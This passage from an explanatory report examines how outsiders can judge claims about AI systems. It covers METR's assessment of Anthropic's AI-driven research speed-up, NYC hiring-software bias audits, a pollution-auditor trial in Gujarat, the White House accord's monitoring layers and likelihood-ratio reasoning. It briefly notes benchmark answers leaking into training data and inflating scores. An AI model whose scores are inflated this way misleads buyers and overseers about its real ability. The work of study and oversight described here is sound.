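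In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, because its earlier experiment with programmers had shown how badly people can judge such speedups. Faster work also may not speed up research by the same amount, since someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the result.

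### What Anthropic removed, and what it had already said

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to tell readers that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

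METR also examined an earlier statement by Anthropic. In a public risk report in August, the company had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

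Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording may have been accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. No outsider could have discovered the problem by testing Anthropic's products, because it lay in the difference between a public document and a private one.

The two versions also had consequences for safety. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

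A reader without access to Anthropic's data can safely conclude that outsiders with a good view of it think the company's models are improving faster than before, and that AI is probably a large part of the reason. The reader also knows that the company's August wording was less informative than its private estimate. These conclusions depend on METR's competence and honesty, but there is some reason to trust METR because it published its disagreements with the company and the weaknesses in its own numbers.

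The reader can't check the factor of two. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against that, but nobody outside can rerun those tests. The reader also can't tell whether another expert would have found the removed evidence as convincing as METR did.

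News reports can easily overstate the finding. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the qualifier "well-specified tasks", which means tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the improvement extends to messier work. The assessment also covers only one company, and a benefits manager can't infer from it that a tool built on Anthropic's models will draft letters twice as well.

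### A prototype for ordinary AI systems

Most organisations buy or build much humbler systems than these. At Carnegie Mellon University, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a method for examining such systems, with four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring the system in use
- interview questions for everyone involved, including managers, engineers, users and the people the system affects
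- a scoring guide that compares both the work and its results with good practice
- a template for the final report, with recommendations, adapted from business accounting

They call this "assurance" rather than "audit" because they want to help organisations improve a system throughout its life, and people tend to associate audits with finding fault afterwards. They use "audit" for an examination of what a system produces, and "assurance" for one that also covers how people built and run it. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both, so the office can't tell from a report's title what its writers examined.

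The Carnegie Mellon team tried the method on two real systems, a tool that labels documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. The team also interviewed six experienced practitioners, and took the results as early evidence that the method is thorough and usable. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers ran both trials themselves and nobody has yet compared the method with a simpler one. The researchers also didn't test whether better procedures lead to better results.

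For the letter tool, an examiner using this method would interview the vendor's engineers about their tests, the manager about why the office wants the tool, the caseworkers about how they check drafts, and some residents about the letters they received. The materials are free online and meant for qualified customers as well as outside experts, so the office's own technical staff could ask the vendor many of the same questions before signing. This wouldn't be an independent audit, and the vendor could refuse to show them its logs, but it has a reason to answer if it wants the contract.

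## Whether audits can be relied on

When a vendor has paid for an independent audit of its tool, a benefits office can rely on the audit only if the auditor examined the claim the office cares about, used data from the tool as customers actually use it, and would have reported a bad result. Audits have often fallen short on each of these conditions. The best evidence of this comes from a New York City law on hiring software and a trial with pollution auditors in India.

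### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

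The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

The auditor has to work out what share of applicants the tool selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group.

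Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

US agencies compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.78 if the tool had selected 39 of them. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require any tool to meet it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

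The auditor doesn't check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. Software that selected applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large sample, so a vendor can't show that its product works by citing its bias audit.

The required figures can also miss bias. If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score), but employers set their own cut-offs, which are rarely the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The women's ratio (their share divided by the men's) is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33.

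### Finding the audits

The city keeps no public list of the audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for them about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside the other companies can tell whether they were breaking the law, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have paid for an audit and not published it. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

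The largest review of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' own websites, and used one report to find others by the same auditor. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. These included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

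The auditors did report unfavorable results, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, because many groups were small. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, there is about a 17% chance that it will select three or fewer people from a group of ten, which would put that group's ratio at 0.6 or lower. But a reassuring ratio can be just as unreliable, mainly because of the data used to calculate it.

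### Invented applicants and missing ones

An auditor may use records of real applicants or, if there are too few, "test data" from some other source. Three quarters of the 44 reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which they used. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, which will look fair to every group however biased the real tool is. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

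The law lets an auditor pool real records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. This may be legal, but a job seeker reading one of these reports can't tell how the tool treats people who apply to the employer that posted it.

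The most common problem was that applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. The auditor must report how many applicants lack this information but leaves them out of the ratios.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated how far each ratio could move. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants didn't give the information. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

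*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the higher one that it selected them all.

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, which is above 0.8. Another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank. The table shows what the ratio would be if all 20 were women and the men's rate stayed at 50%.

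| Unknown women selected | Women's selection rate | Ratio to the men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 45/120, or 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 9 of the 20 | 54/120, or 45% | 0.90 |
| All 20 | 65/120, or 54.2% | 1.08 |

The true ratio could therefore be below the four-fifths line, despite the published 0.9, if as few as 13 of the blanks were rejected women.

Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption. The researchers don't think it likely that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures measure how many ratios are too uncertain to rule out bias, not how many tools are biased. The researchers recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated the unknown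 applicants as a group, which could narrow the range.

Vendors and auditors were less cautious. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor might have been lenient, but employers whose tools failed might also have stopped using them or decided that the law didn't apply.

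### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and could have caught bad audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same material.

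These were potential violations, so some may turn out to be harmless. Still, if most of them are real, the department missed nearly all the problems in the documents it reviewed. It hadn't followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public to find violations, but three quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

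The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, expects stricter enforcement.

During those two years, an employer could truthfully have said "the city checked our audit," but the check gave very little reason to rely on the audit.

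### When the client chooses the auditor

Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in most kinds of auditing. An auditor who reports a bad result risks losing next year's fee, and other potential clients may hear that the auditor is strict and hire someone else. An auditor may be able to keep a client happy without lying, by accepting a narrow assignment, using test data, or taking the most generous reading of an unclear rule.

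A vendor can also quietly hire five auditors and publish only the most favorable report. This gives it the same advantage as a presenter who films five takes of a demonstration and shows only the best, but the audience thinks the evidence comes from an independent expert.

These are reasons to expect audits to be biased, but they don't show by how much. To find out, someone has to measure the same thing as the auditor and compare the results. Economists did this on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state's environmental regulator an audit every year.

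### The Gujarat trial

In Gujarat's system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though there were several safeguards. Auditors needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

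Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The others got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
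- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

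Under the usual arrangement, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Back-checks in a sample of these factories showed that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the factory within the limit. Under the new system, such false readings were 80% less common, or about 6% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The same firm reported more honestly about one factory than about another, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone might check, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

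Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at factories in both groups, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new system. Most of this modest fall came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or having its electricity cut off, for factories that were far over the limit.

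The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Auditors paid a higher fee could still take bribes if nobody back-checked their work, and even with back-checks, lenient auditors could keep attracting clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

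Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But an auditor of hiring software in New York has the same incentive as the auditors they studied, because it also depends on the client for its fee and for next year's work. There is little evidence that software auditors resist this pressure better than environmental engineers do. Still, there is no good reason to apply the 29% figure to AI audits, because nobody has back-checked a comparable sample of them.

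Back-checks would work well for some AI claims. Just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later, a second tester can run the same 60 letters through the same version of the letter tool and count the acceptable drafts. An opinion that an AI company's safeguards are adequate is much harder to back-check, because two competent and honest auditors could disagree.

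Random assignment requires many capable auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working at the factories. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI laboratory, and some may have already worked for it. If there were only three candidates and two had helped design the safeguards, choosing among them at random would achieve little.

Honest audits may also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where a bad reading could lead to a penalty. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but doesn't penalize them for bad ones. Employers might still fear a discrimination lawsuit, but that fear also gives them a reason not to publish the audit.

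### The White House accord

The US government is now encouraging audits of the most powerful AI systems, and the companies will again choose the auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working. A committee of independent board members oversees all this and receives the reports.

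The two-page accord gave no dates, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

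The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will compare it with, and it writes those standards itself. The words "or evaluator" leave room for a firm that only runs tests on a model and may never see the records that an auditor would examine. The reports go to the company's own board, so a benefits manager or a journalist will learn from them only what the company decides to publish.

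The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow assignment and receive a favourable report. It would have kept the same promise as a company that paid for a thorough investigation. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for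 a living* (2026) and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being "undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

Both critics would gain from strict rules on qualifications, which would bring work to established firms and keep new competitors out. But readers can check for themselves whether a two-page document defines independence. The critics' worry about undercutting also fits what happened in Gujarat, where factories could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Gerchick and colleagues, who come from universities and a civil liberties group, also raise the need for licensing and for some way to stop companies shopping for a favourable opinion.

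### Testers who don't take the company's money

A government could test AI systems itself, which would remove the problem of fees. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this, but some people doubt its independence because of its other jobs. When the department renamed and refocused the centre in June 2025, it made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government and asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Staff who test a company's model therefore work for a body that also defends the company's interests abroad. They also answer to an administration that wants AI firms to police themselves. A reader would have more reason to trust the staff if a separate agency promoted the industry, though none of this shows that they have ever softened a result.

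The centre tests companies' models largely under voluntary agreements, and most other outside evaluators also depend on companies' consent, as METR did at Anthropic. An evaluator who hopes to be let in again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, just as a paid auditor does. METR criticised Anthropic anyway, so this incentive doesn't always keep evaluators quiet. But a company can also choose which evaluators to let in, and outsiders will rarely hear from the ones it turned away.

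In New York, an auditor may not be able to examine the system even when the employer is willing. The law applies to the employer, which usually rents the tool from a vendor. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software or training data.

### Accreditation, oversight and payment

Accreditation is the remedy the audit firms mention most readily. An outside body would check that auditors are competent, follow a recognised method and disclose their ties to clients. AI auditing needs something like this because it is so new. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says that the AI safety law Illinois passed in 2026 requires an audit and describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified and subject to compulsory rotation, and they still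 reported false readings. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it gives the rest little reason to do the work honestly.

An overseer could give auditors that reason by checking their work. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created one in 2002 for the auditors of companies listed on the stock market. It is a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, though.

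An overseer of AI audits could repeat a random part of each audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If it rechecks each finding with a 20% probability, an auditor who has falsified ten findings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. The overseer would have to sample findings within every audit, because rechecking one whole audit in five would cover only about one of the six companies in the accord each year. It also needs competent staff and a procedure that they follow, which New York's department didn't have.

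A public register of audits would be cheaper. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all of them, including old versions, on one website. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from quietly replacing one audit with another. The register would work better if companies had to register each audit when it begins. If a company then dismissed a critical auditor halfway through, the register would show an audit that was started but never finished. To end null compliance, employers would also have to register the tools they consider exempt and give their reasons.

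Changing who pays deals with the conflict of interest most directly. A regulator could collect a levy from AI companies, put it in a central fund and assign auditors from an approved list. This is closest to what was done in Gujarat, but it needs a law and enough auditors. Alternatively, the people who rely on an audit could pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

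For a product such as the letter tool, customers could arrange this without waiting for a law. If 200 cities each paid $2,000, they would have $400,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the lightest audit of a leading AI company. An audit of one letter tool should cost much less. The cities could choose the auditor, send their own letters for the test and keep part of the money for a second firm to recheck a random fifth of the results. Some cities would probably wait for the others to pay and then read the report for free. The vendor would also have to open its records, but would find it hard to refuse if the 200 cities made this a condition of buying.

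## How much each kind of evidence should change a non-expert's mind

Suppose the benefits office has watched a demonstration of the letter tool, read a score in the vendor's brochure, run a trial and seen an audit report. The manager still has to decide how much each should change her mind, and a short calculation can help.

### The likelihood ratio

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Forensic scientists measure this with the likelihood ratio. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Relative support for competing propositions* defines it as the probability of the evidence if one account is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first account, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

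To use the ratio, the manager writes her opinion as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a non-expert thinks it equally likely that supervisors would accept 95% or 80% of an AI tool's drafts (odds of 1 to 1). She then sees a polished demonstration. Assume a vendor could produce one 99% of the time with the better tool and 90% of the time with the worse one. Nobody has measured these figures, but they are plausible if the presenter can choose the tasks and retry failures. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so her confidence in the better tool rises from 50% to about 52%.

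Suppose the supervisors in the office's blind trial accept exactly 57 of 60 drafts. If the tool's true acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of this result is 34,220 × *p*⁵⁷ × (1 − *p*)³, where 34,220 is the number of ways to choose which three drafts fail.

| Tool's true rate | Chance of exactly 57 out of 60 | How many times likelier the result is at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 1 |
| 90% | 8.4% | 2.7 |
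| 80% | 0.08% | 280 |

A ratio of 280 raises the manager's confidence that she has the 95% tool rather than the 80% one from 50% to 99.6%. If the alternative had been a 90% tool, the same trial would have raised her confidence only to 73%.

Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, warn that the ratio measures the value of evidence properly only if the two accounts exclude each other and cover every possibility. A tool's true rate could be something other than 95% or 80%, so those two rates don't cover every possibility. If the manager starts by giving rates of 95%, 90% and 80% a one-third chance each, their probabilities after the trial are about 73%, 27% and 0.3%. The trial nearly rules out 80%, but she still has to take 90% seriously.

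The starting odds matter too. In one of Fenton and Neil's examples, a crime happens on an island with 1,000 people besides a suspect called Fred, whose DNA matches a partial profile from the scene. One person in 100 shares that profile, so about ten other islanders would match as well. Without other evidence, the chance that the DNA from the scene isn't Fred's is therefore 10 in 11. Concluding that it is only 1% is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The manager would make the same mistake if she reasoned that a poor tool scores exactly 57 less than once in 1,000 trials, so there must be less than one chance in 1,000 that her tool is poor.

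Explaining what a likelihood ratio means doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of expert testimony. Those who heard the ratio explained were only slightly more likely to give it the right weight, and they committed the prosecutor's fallacy no less often.

A manager who finds odds confusing could count tools instead. Suppose the market has 1,000 tools: 100 good ones that are right 95% of the time and 900 poor ones that are right 80% of the time. If the office tried them all, about 23 of the good tools would score exactly 57, and probably one or none of the poor ones would. A tool with that score is therefore about 97% likely to be good, up from 10% before the test. The polished demonstration would have raised that likelihood from 10% to only 11%.

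### If the vendor chooses the letters

The ratio of 280 holds only if the office draws its letters at random. A vendor that supplies the letters can leave out the kinds its tool gets wrong. If this raises the 80% tool's success rate to 90%, and the vendor of the 95% tool doesn't select its letters this way, the ratio falls to 2.7. If more careful selection raises the worse tool's rate to 94%, the ratio is only 1.06, and the trial is weaker evidence than the polished demonstration.

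If both vendors choose the test letters, a score of 57 out of 60 could even count against the tool. A good tool might succeed on 99% of its hand-picked letters and a worse one on 90%, in which case the worse tool would be about four times as likely to score 57. The supervisors could mark all these trials equally carefully and get the same score each time, so a buyer who hears only the score can't tell how strong the evidence is.

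### Several items from one source

The manager can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent given whether the claim is true. Fenton and Neil give the example of a DNA match with a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness with a ratio of 5. If the witness knows nothing about the DNA test, the combined ratio is 500. If the witness has heard about the match, the combined ratio falls to 300, because the witness is then more likely to identify the suspect whether or not the DNA is the suspect's.

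A vendor's evidence can overlap much more than this. Its brochure, sales presentation and trade magazine article may all report the same test on the same letters. Once the manager has read the brochure, she can predict the contents of the other two, so they should not raise her confidence further.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes a similar test for opinions. If learning one opinion lets you predict another with certainty, the two together provide no more evidence than one. In Barnett's example, one person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions of people judge it from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the one person says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker should still think the two equally likely, because the millions all rely on one method.

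If ten evaluators run the same public benchmark on the same model and get similar scores, it is unlikely that any of them ran the test badly. But if the answers have leaked into the model's training data, all ten scores are too high.

The office's own evidence can overlap as well. If two supervisors mark the same 60 drafts, that is still one trial, so the manager shouldn't multiply 280 by 280. A second trial with 60 fresh letters and the same score would count as further evidence and raise the ratio between 95% and 90% from 2.7 to about 7.4. But if the same caseworker wrote both answer keys and misunderstood a rule, both trials would contain the same mistake.

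### Which method suits which claim

The table compares the main methods, assuming each is done competently. "Hands-on trial" means a planned trial with blind scoring. The ratings are judgements, and a particular demonstration or audit may deserve more or less weight than the table gives it.

| | Demonstration | Hands-on trial | Vendor's own score | Reproducible third-party score | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
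| **Existence** | Strong: one genuine success is enough | Strong: staff see the drafts | Moderate: strong if the vendor releases the outputs | Strong: outsiders can repeat the test | Strong, but a cheaper method will do |
| **Rate** | Weak: the presenter can hide failures | Good: random letters, though 60 leave a wide range | Weak: the vendor can omit tasks and failed runs | Strong for the tasks in the test | Good if the auditor reruns the tests |
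| **Comparison** | Weak: rivals rarely get the same task | Good if rivals or staff answer the same letters | Weak: the vendor picks the rival and the set-up | Strong if the set-ups are fair to both | Moderate: the auditor rarely sees rivals' records |
| **Fitness** | Weak, unless the office chooses the letters | Strong: the office's own letters and staff | Weak: someone else's letters | Moderate at best: depends how similar the tasks are | Moderate if the criteria cover this office's work |
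| **Absence** | Can refute the claim but not support it | Weak: no errors in 60 still allows a 5% rate | Weak: the vendor gains little by searching hard | Moderate: many attempts, but one set-up | Moderate: the auditor can also inspect technical limits |
| **Process** | None: the audience sees only the result | None: the drafts don't reveal how the vendor built the tool | Weak: rests on the vendor's word | Weak: the tester rarely sees internal records | Strong: the auditor can check the records |
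| **Cost to the office** | Very low | About 40 hours of marking, plus preparation | None | None if somebody has already published it | High, unless many customers share it |
| **Time** | About an hour | A few weeks | Minutes to read | Minutes to read | Weeks to months |
| **Goes stale** | When the vendor changes the version | When the model, instructions or incoming letters change | At the next update | At the next update, or when the questions leak | When the system or company changes, often within a year |

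No method gives strong evidence that an AI system lacks a capability. An office that mainly wants to know how good a system's drafts will be can learn more by testing it on the office's own letters than from an audit, and for much less money.

### Judging the evaluators

The office can't check everything itself. Two evaluators might disagree about whether the vendor's safeguards are adequate, and the manager might not understand either report. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice in this position could use to choose reasonably between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

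A novice usually can't check an expert's arguments directly. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other's objections instead. If one evaluator answers every criticism and the other never does, the first probably knows more. The manager could send each evaluator's report to the other and compare the replies. But Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater can outperform a real expert. In the dispute over Arena's rankings, for example, both sides gave detailed answers, so a reader who couldn't follow the statistics would have struggled to decide between them this way.

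Agreement from other experts seems more useful, but the number who agree can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Adding a thousand followers gives an outsider no further reason to believe the guru. In general, a second expert's agreement adds something only if

P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) > P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false).

If a second expert would agree with the first expert 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio of her agreement is 80/80, or 1. If she would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% when it's false, the ratio is 4. Newspapers that repeated METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress added almost nothing to METR's own report, because they would have repeated a mistaken estimate too. A second team that had the same access and did its own analysis would have added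 a good deal.

Philosophers still dispute how widely Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions applies. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that the principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that a person who checks a source before copying it provides some evidence that the source is reliable. This fits the formula above, because someone who checks is less likely to agree with a bad source. A city that bought the letter tool after its own trial therefore provides some evidence for it, while a city that merely copied the first city's purchase provides almost none.

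Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since they record what other experts thought of the candidate. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting on AI audits that includes the auditors' relevant expertise, accreditations and training. But someone still has to judge the accreditors, and Levy notes that in lasting disputes both sides usually have people with excellent credentials. The AI auditing profession also lacks shared standards, according to the field surveys that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites. An evaluator's list of past clients partly reflects which developers were willing to give it access.

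Interests are easier for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored reports on better drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. But if 95% of company-sponsored reports aren't unfavourable, a reader can learn little from one more that isn't. Suppose half the drugs in these reports are good. Even if no good drug ever gets an unfavourable report, learning that a particular drug didn't get one raises the chance that it is good only from 50% to 0.5/0.95, or about 53%.

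The manager can ask an AI auditor how the vendor chose it and whether the vendor has paid it before, both of which are on the *Audit Cards* checklist. She can also ask how often the auditor's clients have received bad results. Levy replies that both sides in a dispute usually have something to gain, and that a novice can't tell whose judgement this has distorted more. That objection is fair when the choice is between two paid auditors, but weaker when the vendor paid only one of them.

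Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people alive today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If a forecaster is repeatedly right about such things, people can recognise her expertise without sharing it. Before the benefits office opens the results of its trial, it could likewise ask each evaluator to write down how many of the 60 drafts the supervisors will accept. One good forecast might be luck, but several would be a reason to trust the evaluator on similar questions.

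This doesn't work for every kind of judgement. Levy observes that when new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the office can see whether an evaluator forecast the tool's accuracy correctly, but it will rarely find out whether a warning about a very rare error was justified, because the error may never happen.

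Levy concludes that novices can use all five sources only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. If they don't know whom to trust to begin with, they lack the expertise to apply the criteria properly. This seems right about disputes over the risks of the most advanced models, where specialists disagree about what would even count as evidence, but it is too pessimistic about the letter tool. Levy accepts that some track records are easy to understand, and adds that disputes with such records tend not to last. The office's dispute with its vendor can be one of these, because marking letters for a few weeks would settle most of it.

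### What to check first

A check is worth doing only if some plausible result would change the office's decision. The office should start with the cheapest of these checks and stop as soon as one rules the tool out.

1. **Ask for the claim and the test in writing.** ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025), a form for local governments, asks the vendor what the system does, how the vendor trained it and what data it used to test performance. The vendor fills in the form itself, so good answers should move the manager only slightly. If it can't say what test produced the 95%, she should ignore the figure. She should also ask whether it will allow a trial and accept the contract terms below, because a refusal may end the matter at no cost.
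2. **Look up independent scores for the model inside the tool.** This takes minutes. A high score says little about benefits letters, but a very low one on reading and writing tasks could rule the tool out.
3. **Run five random letters live.** If the tool drafts all five acceptably, the ratio between a 95% tool and an 80% one is about 2.4, which moves even odds to 70%. If two or more fail, the result is nearly 12 times likelier from the worse tool. The session takes no longer than a polished demonstration and is far more informative.
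4. **Run the blind trial.** The law firm Reed Smith recommends pilots with several suppliers, using real-world data. Adding a second tool to the same 60 letters costs the two supervisors about 20 more hours of marking, and gives the office a fair comparison.
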